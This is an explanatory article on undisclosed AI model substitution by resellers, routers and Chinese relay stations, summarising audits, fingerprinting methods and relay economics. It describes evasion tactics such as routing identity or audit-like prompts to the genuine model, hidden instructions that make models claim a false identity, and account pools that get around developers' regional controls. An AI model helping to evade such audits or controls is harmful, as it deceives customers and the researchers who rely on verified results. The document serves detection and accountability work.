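# Undisclosed model substitution by AI resellers and platforms

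## How a request reaches a model and where it can be swapped

Undisclosed model substitution is the practice of answering a request with a different AI model, or a different version, from the one the service names. The service may be a reseller of access to other companies' models, a routing service that spreads requests over many suppliers, a hosting company that runs openly published models on its own machines, or an app with a built-in chatbot. The customer receives text and a label giving the claimed model, which is the one the service says it runs and charges for. The customer can't see the backend, which is the model and software that actually produce the answer. Because a weaker model still writes fluent text, a swap can go unnoticed for a long time and do much more harm than one poor answer. For example, a researcher who publishes test results for a named model may have measured a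 different one.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, introduced FlashProve, an open-source prototype aimed at this gap, in *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2 November 2026). As Constantin describes it in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (2026), a provider publishes a short code that commits it to one set of weights (the numbers, fixed in training, that define a model), and each reply comes with a cryptographic proof that those weights produced it.

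### From the app to the machine

A student types a question into a study app that advertises GPT-5, a model made by the American company OpenAI. The app's server adds instructions, settings and a model name, then sends the request to an endpoint, which is one model name offered at one provider's web address. If that address belongs to OpenAI, or to a cloud company OpenAI has authorised, the app is using the official API (application programming interface, the channel through which one program sends requests to another). Otherwise, the request might go first to a router, software that decides which model or host receives each request, and then to a reseller, who has some arrangement for getting answers. Finally, a computer loads a set of weights and produces the answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The answer returns to the student by the same route.

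The app's operator is the first party that can swap the model. It can name a cheaper model in the request while the app still displays "GPT-5" to the user. The companies that handle the request after that will then have supplied exactly the model the app requested.

The router's operator has more opportunity to swap the model. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (Wang and Tian, 2026) divides a route into four parts: the provider, the model, the account with that provider, and the web address. Commercial routers such as OpenRouter and Cloudflare AI Gateway select all four for each request and determine when a failure at one provider justifies trying another. The operator also writes the records that explain these choices and set the charge, so a customer who disputes a bill is relying on the operator's own evidence.

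A reseller can do all of this too. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that encryption doesn't prevent it, because each connection is encrypted separately and the reseller decrypts the request before forwarding it over a second connection. Between the two connections, the reseller can read the request, change the instructions, choose another model or edit the answer.

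The request last reaches the host, the company whose machine runs the model. The host can load different weights from the ones ordered, or load the right ones but lower the reasoning budget, which limits how much intermediate working the model can generate before it answers.

Wu and colleagues point out that when several intermediaries handle a request, the reply may reveal a problem but not who caused it. A reseller can buy in good faith from a supplier who cheats, so evidence against a service often establishes that it delivered the wrong model without establishing who made the substitution.

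### Why the label proves nothing, and the model's own word little

The reply arrives as a small structured file, and the server that sends it fills in the field for the model name. A reseller who has swapped GPT-5 for another model can copy the name from the customer's request into that field. The reseller can also set the field that reports how many tokens the request used, which usually determines the bill. Wu and colleagues rely on neither the name nor the bill, because the reseller controls both.

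Asking a model what it is mostly fails to reveal a substitution, and cannot distinguish a large model from a smaller one in the same family. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) put identity questions to the original and compressed versions of four open models, 500 times each. The replies gave only a family name and a developer ("Gemma", "Google DeepMind"). When the researchers asked directly about size or compression, fewer than 5% of replies were right, and many were refusals or invented figures.

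A model's answer about its identity can help reveal a switch between companies' models, but an operator can make that answer less reliable with one hidden instruction. Cai and colleagues used such an instruction to tell Gemma, Mistral and Qwen models that they were Meta's LLaMA, and identifying the models by the names they gave became much less accurate. Some replies still contradicted the instruction, including one that named Mistral AI as the developer. To avoid such slips, an operator could also detect questions about the model's identity and send them to the genuine model, while sending everything else to the cheap one.

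### The kinds of switch

The crudest substitution is to serve another company's model. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested 24 endpoints at three shadow APIs, unofficial paid services that claim to give access to a developer's model but don't document how they get it. They used fingerprinting, which guesses the model by comparing its replies to set questions with those of known models. At two of the three services, the answers sold as GPT-5 most resembled those of GLM-4-9B, a small open model from China. Such a match supports a claim about which model is running but does not prove it.

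A seller can also substitute a smaller model from the same family. Meta published Llama 3.1 in versions with 405 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers in a model's weights). Cai and colleagues' standard example is a customer who orders the larger version and gets the smaller one, which shares much of its style and needs a fraction of the hardware.

The version served can also be older or newer than the one sold. In the audit by Zhang and colleagues, the model that one shadow API sold as DeepSeek-Chat matched an older release of the V3 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. At two of the services, the model sold as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched the newer Gemini 2.5 Flash. Even an unannounced upgrade can cause problems for a developer whose software depends on how one version behaves.

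A quantized copy is the claimed model with its weights stored in fewer bits. Storing 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each instead of 16 cuts the memory they need from 140 gigabytes to 70, so the host needs about half as many chips to hold them. The quantized copy can answer some prompts differently, though often not by much.

The hardest substitution to classify is the right model run with less reasoning, because the label is accurate but the customer does not get the product it describes. All three services that Zhang and colleagues audited sold a Gemini 2.5 Flash that fingerprinted correctly. Yet its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical examination questions, was about 37%, against 83.82% through Google's official API. The researchers conjecture that the sellers ran the authentic model with its thinking budget off or sharply cut. That would fit the results, since the model would keep its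 answering style but get more hard questions wrong. Nobody outside the services could confirm this, and the researchers also list other mechanisms that would leave the fingerprint intact, such as wrong settings and cutting off long inputs.

Any of these substitutions can also be partial, meaning that the operator sends some requests to the claimed model and the rest to the substitute. A customer who checks a handful of answers may well find nothing wrong.

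### Deliberate, accidental and disclosed

A provider may switch models for reasons other than fraud. Cai and colleagues give the example of load balancing, in which the system sends a request to a less busy variant when the requested version is busy. They call this potentially benign in intent but still count it as breaking an implicit contract if the customer does not know. Bugs can produce similar symptoms without any switch. A host can run the right weights and still give worse answers than the developer's own service because its template for wrapping the user's message is faulty or its sampling settings are wrong.

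Whether a substitution is disclosed matters more than the motive for it. In its *provider routing* documentation, OpenRouter tells customers that hosts may offer an open model at various levels of quantization and that quantized models may do worse on certain prompts. It also explains how to filter hosts by level. For customers who express no preference, one version of the documentation describes the default as spreading requests over hosts with priority to price, while another describes it as balancing price against speed and reliability. A customer who never opens the settings could get a compressed copy of an open model. That may be a poor default for some uses, but OpenRouter has published the rule and lets customers opt out.

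Permission can also depend on circumstances. Wang and Tian describe a customer who wants supplier A and accepts supplier B only after A fails, for example by timing out. The router keeps to the agreement if it uses B after A times out, but breaks it if it goes straight to B. The same model on the same machine may produce the same text in both cases, so an outsider who sees only the final text cannot tell them apart.

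Intent is even harder to establish. Zhang and colleagues use the phrase "deceptive model claim" for an endpoint sold under one name whose fingerprint matches another, but they say the phrase describes the mismatch, not the operator's state of mind. Some behaviour would still be hard to explain innocently. For example, a service that used the advertised model for well-known test questions and a cheaper one for everything else would need code written for that purpose.

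### What the customer expects, stated formally

A language model does not normally return one fixed answer. It assigns probabilities to possible continuations and draws from them, so the same question can produce different text each time. Cai and colleagues therefore state the problem in probabilities. Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, and P_spec(y|x) for the probability that the specified model gives answer y to prompt x. The customer expects answers drawn from P_spec(y|x) and receives answers drawn from P_actual(y|x), the distribution the backend really produces. The service is honest if

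P_actual(y|x) = P_spec(y|x) for every prompt x that customers send,

and substitution, in this formulation, means that the two sides differ for at least some prompts.

The equation has to hold for every prompt, because an operator who recognises an auditor's questions can satisfy it on all of them and break it for paying customers. It also compares answers, but the customer's contract is for a particular model. A bug in the host's software can make the two sides differ even though the weights are right, and a very close imitation could make them almost equal even though the weights are wrong. A statistical test that finds a difference therefore doesn't show, without further evidence, that the host used another model.

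Partial substitution turns the actual distribution into a mixture. If the operator sends each request to the claimed model with probability p, and otherwise to a substitute with distribution P_alt, the customer receives

P_mixed(y|x) = p · P_spec(y|x) + (1 − p) · P_alt(y|x).

Suppose the claimed model answers 95% of a set of questions correctly and the substitute answers 45%. A full swap lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. With p = 0.8, so that one request in five goes to the substitute, accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 45% = 85%. This 10-point drop is much easier to mistake for a temporary dip in performance or an unlucky batch of questions. The operator can also raise p whenever incoming prompts look like an audit.

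### What a swap earns

In late 2025, the official price of GPT-5, which Zhang and colleagues used in their cost estimates, was $1.25 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. At that price, a request with 1,000 tokens of each costs $0.01125 ($0.00125 for input and $0.01 for output). A reseller who charges customers the same price and buys every answer from OpenAI at the list price has nothing left over. If a substitute backend costs a tenth as much, or $0.001125 per request, the reseller keeps the remaining $0.010125.

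| Requests swapped | Average cost per request | Margin per request | Margin on a million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.01125 | $0 | $0 |
| One in five | $0.009225 | $0.002025 (18% of the price) | $2,025 |
| All | $0.001125 | $0.010125 (90% of the price) | $10,125 |

Swapping the model on one request in five earns a seller a fifth as much as swapping it on every request, but for a seller with no other margin, that is still enough to make the business profitable.

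Discounts strengthen the incentive to swap models. A reseller who sells at half the official price loses $0.005625 on every genuine request bought at list price, and has to swap the model on about 56% of requests to break even. At a 20% discount, the figure is about 22%. This arithmetic assumes that the seller has no cheaper source of the real model, which an outsider usually cannot know, so a low price is only a reason for suspicion. Wu and colleagues found answers that differed from the official ones at seven of ten cheap resellers and at two of ten that charged the official price or more. The difference is suggestive, but the sample was not random and the result missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Zhang and colleagues found no relation between price and lost accuracy across their 24 endpoints, and conclude that paying more does not protect buyers. Those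 endpoints came from only three sellers, too few to support that conclusion.

A reseller can also cut the model's reasoning budget, which lowers its upstream bill if the developer charges for thinking as output. But a reseller that passes on the true token count also collects less from the customer. It profits from the saving if the customer pays a flat monthly fee, as in many apps, or if it overstates the count.

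### The market for lemons

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof described what can happen to a market when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers do not. His example was used cars, where a bad car is called a "lemon". Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars find that price too low and withdraw, so the average quality falls and buyers offer even less.

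The prices above show how this could happen among resellers. Suppose buyers value a genuine GPT-5 answer at $0.015 and a substitute's at $0.002, and half of the sellers swap models. Buyers who know these figures but can't tell which sellers swap will offer about $0.0085. A genuine answer costs $0.01125 to supply, so the honest sellers lose money and leave. Buyers then cut their offer to $0.002, which still covers the swappers' cost. *LLM eBay* (2026) describes the same spiral in the trade in fine-tuned models (models trained further for a special purpose). Zhang and colleagues see the precondition for it in shadow APIs, where sellers know how they route requests but users see only a name and a price.

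The lemons argument applies only when buyers cannot judge quality and nothing else separates good sellers from bad, such as a reputation worth protecting, a warranty, an independent test or a trusted alternative seller. For many customers, the official API is that alternative, which limits how far resellers can lower quality. The argument is strongest for people in China, Russia or Iran, who cannot reach OpenAI's API directly.

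The buyer of a model's answer may never discover that the model was swapped, unlike the buyer of a bad used car, who finds out when it breaks down. That makes the answer closer to what economists call a credence good, such as a car repair that may not have been necessary. *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (2026) notes that customers in such markets cannot discipline sellers by choosing better, and that fraud is often impossible to prove. Buyers who never learn that they were cheated have no reason to offer less, so prices need not fall, and the seller keeps what it saves by substituting a cheaper model. One of the shadow APIs whose GPT-5 answers resembled GLM-4-9B was charging the full official price.

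Certification could in principle break the pattern. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026), a user study built around a simulated lemons market for AI systems, argues that even a simple badge can help if it reliably marks the bad products. It also argues that some bad products score well in outside tests, which gives their sellers a reason to advertise the scores. Zhang and colleagues saw "model verification passed" badges on several resellers' pricing pages and count such claims as unverifiable.

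## The audit of seventeen unofficial API sellers

The most detailed evidence about resellers comes from a study of shadow APIs by Zhang and colleagues at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security, a German research institute. They released the study in March 2026 and later revised it. *API-TAIL* (2026), a paper on a newer detection method, cites the study as accepted by the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security.

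The researchers identified 17 sellers but tested only three, where 11 of 24 endpoints failed a fingerprint test. They did not measure what share of calls went to the wrong model, but SOCRadar, a security company, told its readers that a swap happens in nearly half of all calls at the 17 services.

### Tracing the sellers through research code

Zhang and colleagues began their search for sellers with the papers accepted at two leading 2024 conferences, ICLR for machine learning and ACL for computational linguistics. Of these 4,183 papers, 2,113 had published code. Among them were 92 projects that called a language model through an API, and 21 of the 92 (22.8%) contained the web address of at least one unofficial seller. The researchers then searched GitHub for those addresses. They found more projects, some with the addresses of other sellers, and repeated the search until they found nothing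 new. They ended with 17 sellers and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed.

The 22.8% figure is more informative because it has a known denominator. The researchers found the 187 papers by following links, so that count doesn't show how common the practice is across research. A seller's address in a paper's code also shows only that the code could call that seller, and the published results may have come from elsewhere. The counts of 5,966 citations and 58,639 GitHub stars are even harder to use, because the researchers attribute both to the most popular seller in one passage and to the whole group in another.

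Most of the sellers were nearly anonymous. Only one held the registration that China requires of websites, and only one other could be found in a business registry. Payment records mostly pointed to private individuals. Eleven of the 17 used OneAPI or its descendant NewAPI, free programs that pool many suppliers behind one address. All 17 often changed suppliers without giving customers detailed notice.

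Some sellers were fairly open about this. The one the researchers call E drew on more than 54 suppliers and labelled some of its offers as distilled (imitations trained on another model's answers), degraded or of undisclosed origin. Another, run by a laboratory at a prestigious Chinese university, marked some of its models as coming from unknown sources. Four of the 17 sellers had closed by the time of the revision.

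### Eight models at three sellers

The researchers tested sellers A, E and H, which were popular, stayed reachable throughout and sold models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Individuals ran A and E, while H was the registered company. The researchers picked eight models with help from OpenRouter's usage ranking for November 2025. Three were from OpenAI, three from Google and two from DeepSeek, which gave 24 endpoints across the three sellers. They ran each experiment three times between September and December 2025 and compared the results with those from the official APIs. At seller E, they bought only the offers labelled as coming from the official source, so its results describe the better part of its catalogue.

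On AIME 2025 (a competition mathematics exam) and GPQA Diamond (doctoral-level science questions), the average gap from the official API was 2.64 percentage points at seller E, 6.46 at H and 9.81 at A. Some models had much larger gaps. At seller A, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 40 points below Google's own service on AIME, and DeepSeek-Reasoner scored almost 39 points below DeepSeek's.

The researchers tested one model from each developer on medical and legal questions. GPT-5-mini's scores hardly changed, while DeepSeek-Chat's fell by a few points at most sellers and by about ten on the legal questions at seller A. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores fell sharply at every seller, from 83.82% to about 37% on MedQA and from 77% to between 34% and 37% on the legal questions. The reported average losses of 15 to 17 points per seller in these two fields come almost entirely from this model.

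The sellers' models scored as safer than the official ones in some cases and less safe in others. The researchers sent harmful requests and had another model grade the replies, with higher scores for more harmful answers. In one test, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90 through Google and 0.67 to 0.68 through the sellers. In another, GPT-5-mini scored 0.02 through OpenAI and 0.04 through seller A, both close to zero. The Gemini gap matters more because anyone who measured the model through these sellers would have judged it safer than it was. The lower scores may not reflect better safeguards, since the grader also considered whether a reply was a valid answer, and a model could therefore score lower by answering badly.

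The researchers used a fingerprinting tool called LLMmap to identify the models. All eight official endpoints matched the models they were named for, but 11 of the sellers' 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model.

| Sold as | Seller | Closest match | What the match would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | A, E | GLM-4-9B | Small open model |
| GPT-4o-mini | H | Qwen2.5-7B | Small open model |
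| DeepSeek-Chat | H | Gemma-2-9B | Small open model |
| DeepSeek-Chat | A | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Older release |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | A, H | DeepSeek-Chat | Version without reasoning |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | A, E | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Newer release |
| GPT-4o-mini | A | GPT-4o | Larger model |
| GPT-5-mini | H | GPT-5 | Larger model |

Another 12.5%, or three endpoints, matched the right name but lay unusually far from the official model's fingerprint. The researchers set the threshold at 1.2 times the official endpoint's own distance. Five endpoints exceed that threshold based on the distances in an earlier version of the paper, so the 12.5% is less certain than the 45.83%.

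Response times and answer lengths were also erratic, in some cases varying more than twice as much as on the official APIs. Frequent changes of supplier would explain that, but so would overloaded servers.

### How much a failed fingerprint proves

Nobody outside the three sellers knows what they were running, so Zhang and colleagues tested their methods on honest and deceptive endpoints whose true backends they knew. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the honest endpoints and missed 5% of the deceptive ones. Model Equality Testing, a distribution test they used as a cross-check, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%. If LLMmap's error rate were the same at real sellers, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so error alone could not plausibly account for 11 flagged endpoints.

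The rate may not carry over. *KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested both tools on 16 endpoints that were serving the right model. LLMmap flagged five of them and the distribution test flagged one. *KBF* then varied things that an honest reseller might also vary, such as the instructions placed before the question or the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. In 30 trials with the right model, LLMmap raised 19 false alarms and the distribution test raised 29.

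The error rate of five in 16 is probably too high for the CISPA audit. Fang and colleagues were promoting a rival method and had to adapt LLMmap to their purpose. In the CISPA study, LLMmap also identified all eight official endpoints correctly, which would happen only about one time in twenty at that error rate. If the rate did apply, one would expect seven or eight false alarms among 24 honest endpoints, and the audit's 11 would look much less damning. The false alarms under changed instructions are more worrying, because resellers often add their own instructions. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, found the same weakness in their own test. For some models, even a minor change of settings could make the right model fail.

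#### The GPT-5 that matched a small model

The study identified the endpoints sold as GPT-5 at A and E as GLM-4-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. This is hard to believe, because the endpoints scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, an exam on which GPT-5 gets most answers right. Qwen2.5-7B, an open model of similar size, solved only one problem in 30 (3.33%) on the exam in the same study, and GLM-4-9B should have done badly too. Zhang and colleagues suggest that some scientific benchmarks may make substitution harder to detect, but this doesn't explain how such a small model could have solved the problems.

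More likely, LLMmap misidentified the model. It picks the nearest entry in a library of 60 models, even if the real one isn't there. The library lacked several strong models in wide use at the time, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4 Fast and GLM 4.6. GLM 4.6 comes from the same developer as GLM-4-9B, so the two might well resemble each other. The matches were also loose, at distances of about 21 and 23.5, compared with 13 between the official GPT-5 endpoint and its own library entry.

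The sellers may instead have sent hard mathematics questions to GPT-5 and the fingerprinting questions to a cheaper model, or they may have served GPT-5 with hidden instructions that changed its style. In the distribution test, the answers from A and E differed from the official ones on both AIME and GPQA, so these endpoints probably differed from OpenAI's in some way. But the evidence does not show that customers who paid for GPT-5 received GLM-4-9B.

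#### The Gemini that matched and still failed

Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at all three sellers. The researchers conjectured that the sellers had cut its reasoning, but this may not be enough to explain the sharp drop in accuracy. DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason before it answers, scored 73% on the same medical questions through its official API, so it would be surprising if Gemini 2.5 Flash scored only half that just because it had stopped reasoning.

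The question-by-question counts allow another explanation. In the first run, the three sellers all scored between 36.6% and 37.3% on the medical exam, and each got only 20 to 25 questions right that Google's service had got wrong. That is roughly what one would expect if the genuine model were losing half its answers, for example because something cut replies off before the final choice. The similar scores also point to a shared cause. The sellers may have used the same supplier, or the audit's requests may have contained a setting that all three handled differently from Google. Whatever the cause, customers got far worse answers than the official API gave, and checking the model's identity would not have warned them.

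The distribution test would not have been a reliable warning either. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed it on AIME at all three sellers. Gemini 2.5 Pro also passed at seller A, with no sign of a difference, although its accuracy on AIME was 40 points lower than Google's. An earlier version of the paper interpreted Gemini 2.5 Pro's passes as a sign that the sellers had served it faithfully, which is hard to reconcile with that drop.

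#### The switches that look like upgrades

Four of the 11 failures point to a newer or larger model than the customer ordered. The evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.0 Flash at A and E, where the replies were close to the fingerprint of Gemini 2.5 Flash and the distribution test rejected them on both AIME and GPQA. This pattern would appear if a seller simply pointed the old model name at the current release.

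The apparent substitution makes financial sense for seller A, which charged more for Gemini 2.0 Flash than Google charged for the newer model. It is harder to explain for seller E, which charged $0.29 per million output tokens when Google charged $2.50 for the newer model, and for seller H, which charged $2.18 for GPT-5-mini when OpenAI charged $10 for GPT-5. Either these two sellers had a very cheap source or LLMmap confused two related models. The 45.83% figure counts endpoints that did not resemble the named model, including some that may have served a better one, so it can't be used as the rate of cheating to save money.

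#### The researchers' own limits

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they had no access to the sellers' systems and could not distinguish between some finer details of how a model was run. They describe the audit as a snapshot of a fast-changing market. They chose sellers by their popularity in research code, so the sample may not represent the whole market. The audit covered only three developers, and the official models may have changed without notice while it was under way. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that shadow APIs in general could not be treated as reliable official models. In the revised version, they limit that conclusion to the endpoints they tested.

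### Price and value

The researchers found that price did not predict lost accuracy. They ran a regression on all 24 endpoints that also included the fingerprint distance, whether the fingerprint matched and whether the model was a reasoning model. For example, Seller A charged the full official price for all three GPT models, and two failed fingerprinting. Seller E charged a little over 70% of the official price, and one failed.

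Zhang and colleagues also describe three pricing patterns. In what they call an information premium, the seller charges far more than the developer does. A, for example, charged more than seven times Google's price for Gemini 2.0 Flash and delivered what looked like the newer model. In discount-substitution, the seller charges the official price but delivers a cheap model, and their example is A's GPT-5. In a resale markup, the seller adds a modest surcharge and still swaps the model. Their example is H's GPT-5, sold at 9% above the official price, but that endpoint matched GPT-5. H's GPT-4o-mini is a better example, because it carried the same surcharge and matched Qwen2.5-7B.

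The researchers' estimate of what customers lost rests on the assumption that sellers billed for as many tokens as the official API returned. For 1,273 GPT-5 queries, the official API returned tokens worth $14.84 at OpenAI's prices, while the sellers returned tokens worth between $5.35 and $7.77. The researchers treat most of the gap as money the sellers kept, but they worked from token counts, not bills. A seller that charged only for the tokens it delivered would also have collected less. The customer's loss would then be in the quality of the answers, and the seller's profit would have to come from paying less for those answers.

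### Later audits of other sellers

The CISPA researchers withheld the sellers' names and did not contact them, so the paper contains no replies from them. They plan to give other researchers controlled access to the identifying evidence, within legal and ethical limits. Without that access, outsiders cannot repeat the audit on the same three services. Later audits have covered other sellers and used other methods.

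Fang and colleagues built their test on questions about obscure facts that a model answers consistently, including ones it consistently gets wrong. They tested 42 endpoints on eleven reseller platforms and flagged 12. Ten of the 12 were endpoints for Claude models, and Claude Opus 4.6 was flagged on seven of the ten platforms that sold it. The GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek models they tested passed on every platform. In the CISPA results, however, GPT and DeepSeek endpoints often failed. The difference could come from the sellers, the date or the method.

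This audit also provides better evidence about price than the CISPA regression, because it compares the same model at two prices from the same seller, which removes much of what could obscure the effect of price. Seven platforms sold the same Claude models at two prices. Claude Opus 4.6 failed on five of the seven platforms at the lower price but on only one at the higher price. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed on two at the lower price and one at the higher. A seller's cheaper tier therefore seems to be a warning sign, although buyers can't infer quality by comparing prices across sellers.

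*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which offer many developers' models through one account. It too reports silent substitutions, along with gateways where models lost what the user had said earlier in a conversation, and charges that differed from the published prices.

In an audit of 20 resellers, Wu and colleagues also tested whether such results last. They compared the resellers' answers for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 with the official ones, and repeated the comparison 11 to 18 days later for 35 combinations of seller and model. Seven of the 35 gained or lost a flag. Some of these changes were small differences near the threshold, but one seller that charged the official price went from matching GPT-6 Astra to scoring about 25 points below it. That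 seller sometimes answered that the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, and at other times answered the same question correctly. This would fit a seller that had begun sending part of its traffic to an older model.

Wu and colleagues do not name a substitute in any of these cases. In their pilot, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 6 to 20 out of 40 when they removed an instruction about refusals from their requests, so a reseller's hidden instructions could lower accuracy as much as a cheaper model would.

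The researchers also found that, for identical requests, five sellers reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did, a discrepancy that a check of the model would miss. They could compare usage with the account balance at only one of the five, where the customer paid for the extra tokens. The seller may have added a long hidden instruction to each request or inflated the count.

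### Results credited to the wrong model

Other researchers build on published results about GPT-5 or Gemini, and peer reviewers have no reason to question saved answers that look normal. Someone who tested Gemini 2.5 Flash through any of the three sellers would have wrongly concluded that Google's model fails almost two-thirds of medical exam questions. They might also have concluded that it resists harmful requests better than it does.

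No one knows how many published results are wrong in this way. Zhang and colleagues chose not to rerun the 187 papers' experiments, partly because the services were unstable and partly to keep the papers' authors anonymous. Many of the papers also predate the audit, so the sellers may have been running different backends at the time.

The researchers roughly estimate that rerunning the affected papers would cost between $115,000 and $140,000. They assume that 30% of the papers, or about 56, would need to be rerun, each requiring $50 to $500 for API access and $2,000 for a researcher's time. They call the 30% conservative because 45.83% of endpoints failed fingerprinting, but that rate comes from 24 endpoints in late 2025 and is weak evidence about older papers that used other models and sellers. The estimate also leaves out the cost of later work that relied on a false result, which could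 be more than the cost of the reruns.

The researchers have been notifying the affected papers' authors, some of whom have acknowledged the notices. The researchers present the notices as alerts about where the data came from, not accusations of misconduct, since no norm required authors to verify an endpoint when most of the papers were written. They also informed the developers of the three model families and received partial acknowledgement.

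### The proposed checklist

Their main advice is to use the official API. For researchers who cannot, an earlier version of the paper sets out four checks to make before collecting any data, and a failure on any of them rules the endpoint out:

- Send at least 24 LLMmap questions. The endpoint fails if the closest match is another model or if the distance is more than 1.2 times the official one.
- Run Model Equality Testing on at least 500 samples. The endpoint fails if the test finds a statistically significant difference from the official answers.
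- Run a benchmark in at least three separate sessions. The endpoint fails if accuracy varies by more than 5 percentage points (measured as a standard deviation) or if response times vary by more than 15% of their average.
- Check that a registered and identifiable legal entity runs the service.

The published paper should then state the endpoint's full web address, the claimed model version, the access date, the price tier, the accuracy of each run and the results of the first two checks. The researchers also want conference reviewers to treat an undisclosed or unverified third-party endpoint as a risk to reproducibility. They ask developers to relax regional restrictions, offer academic prices and provide a way to confirm a model's identity.

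Recording the address and date takes little effort and would let later readers discover that a paper had relied on a bad seller. The four checks are less dependable. An endpoint that serves the advertised model with slightly different settings could fail the distribution test, as the trials by Fang and colleagues suggest, and one that serves a substitute could pass all four checks. Seller H's Gemini 2.5 Flash matched its fingerprint at an acceptable distance, passed the distribution test on AIME and came from a registered company. The benchmark check compares an endpoint's sessions only with one another, so a model that scored 37% every time would pass that check too.

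Researchers could close this gap by comparing a seller's average accuracy with the official API's on their own task, though this requires someone with official access. One comparison before the experiment starts is not enough if sellers change their backends within weeks. Wu and colleagues recommend repeating the comparison with fresh official answers each time, while keeping the questions, settings and scoring rules the same.

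## China's relay stations for Claude and GPT

Anthropic and OpenAI do not sell access to their models in mainland China. Many developers there instead use a relay station (*zhongzhuanzhan*, also translated as "transfer station"). This is a server, usually abroad, that passes a customer's request to the model through an account the operator controls, then sends back the answer. The customer pays the operator in yuan.

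### Why developers use relays

Anthropic has the strictest controls. In *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China*, an article for the newsletter ChinaTalk, Qian explains that the company leaves China off its list of supported countries and checks new customers' phone numbers, payment cards and billing addresses. In September 2025 it barred any business more than half owned by companies based in an unsupported region, wherever that business operates. In April 2026 it began asking some users for a government photo ID and a live selfie. It also bans accounts it suspects people in China control, according to *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions*. Chinese users often complain of losing access without warning, a problem that relay customers leave to the operator.

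Relays charge much less than the official price, which suggests that the restrictions are not the only reason for the trade, since sellers of hard-to-get goods usually charge more. Qian found that relays usually ask about 1 yuan for tokens that cost $1 from the developer, roughly a seventh of the official price. *Why are the tokens so cheap in China?*, written by a Chinese user, describes dozens of relays on the shopping site Taobao charging between a fifth and a tenth of the official price.

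Relays are also convenient because one account gives access to models from many developers. Hanzhi Liu, a doctoral student at the University of California, Santa Barbara, who later led a study of relays, used them for their low prices and easy access, Liu told *China News Weekly* (中国新闻周刊) for its article *这门“躺赚”的生意，要凉了？* (2026).

### From account suppliers to developers

Lenhard (2026), in *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, a post on the blog of the company Vectoral, divides the trade into four layers:

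- Account suppliers sell accounts with AI companies, along with means of paying for them.
- Wholesalers, known as account pools, combine dozens or hundreds of these accounts into a single supply and switch to others when an AI company closes some.
- Relay stations sell that supply to the public, handle billing and customer support, and compete on price.
- The buyers are mostly individual developers and small companies, though some larger customers use relays to collect answers for training other models.

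The layers overlap because many operators run both a pool and a relay. Qian also describes sellers who buy from a relay in bulk and resell to individuals on Taobao. Few participants control the whole chain, so when an AI company shuts down one relay, that relay's suppliers and customers remain available to other relays.

A chain this long also makes a swapped model hard to trace. If a wholesaler loses a batch of Claude accounts, it can refuse requests or answer them with another model, and the relays that buy from it may not know whether it has switched models.

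Starting a relay takes little money or skill. One operator, whom *China News Weekly* calls Mo Li, put the cost at 2,000 to 5,000 yuan (roughly $300 to $700). Free software handles the forwarding, customer accounts and billing. One such program, NewAPI, has been downloaded 1.25 million times, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). The software is legitimate, and Lenhard notes that many companies use it to manage their own accounts. An operator who has invested so little has less to lose from a bad reputation than an established company, and can reopen under another name.

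### How many relays there are

In September 2026 the internet security company Team Cymru published a count of relay servers. Its researchers confirmed 10,867 relays in eight days of scanning data, and their total later grew to more than 80,000 (Markovic, 2026, in the security news site Help Net Security). Press reports have given the count as both 10,800 and 80,000. The published details about software and hosting describe the first 10,867.

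Both figures count servers rather than sellers. One business can run several servers, and some developers run a relay only for themselves. The first count may also have missed many relays. Of the 10,867 servers, 10,809 ran one of two related programs, sub2api and Claude Relay Service, whereas Lenhard found that almost every relay he examined ran NewAPI or OneAPI, the program it is based on. The most likely explanation is that Team Cymru identified relays by signs of the first two programs and missed most relays running other software.

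The company did not test which models the relays served, but its traffic records show that seventeen relays in one American cluster sent about 81 gigabytes of data directly to Anthropic's API over eight days. At least some relays therefore pass requests to the real Claude, though the records don't show whether those seventeen did so for every request. The other relays in the cluster were not necessarily cheating, because a relay that buys from a wholesaler would have no direct connection to Anthropic.

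### The multiplier and what low prices suggest

Relays quote their prices as a multiplier (*beilü*), the fraction of the official price that they deduct from the customer's balance. If a developer uses tokens that would cost $20 from Anthropic, a relay with a multiplier of 0.1 deducts $2. At 0.03, which Mo Li gave as the low point of the price war among relays, it deducts 60 cents. If the customer bought the balance at a discount, the real price is lower than the multiplier suggests.

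Lenhard found an even cheaper package, which gave $3,333 worth of Anthropic usage for 425 yuan. That is 0.13 yuan, or less than two American cents, for each dollar of usage at official prices. Lenhard's post mistakenly gives the figure as $0.13. The ten cheapest of the 49 relays that Vectoral tracks had median discounts of 94% to 98%.

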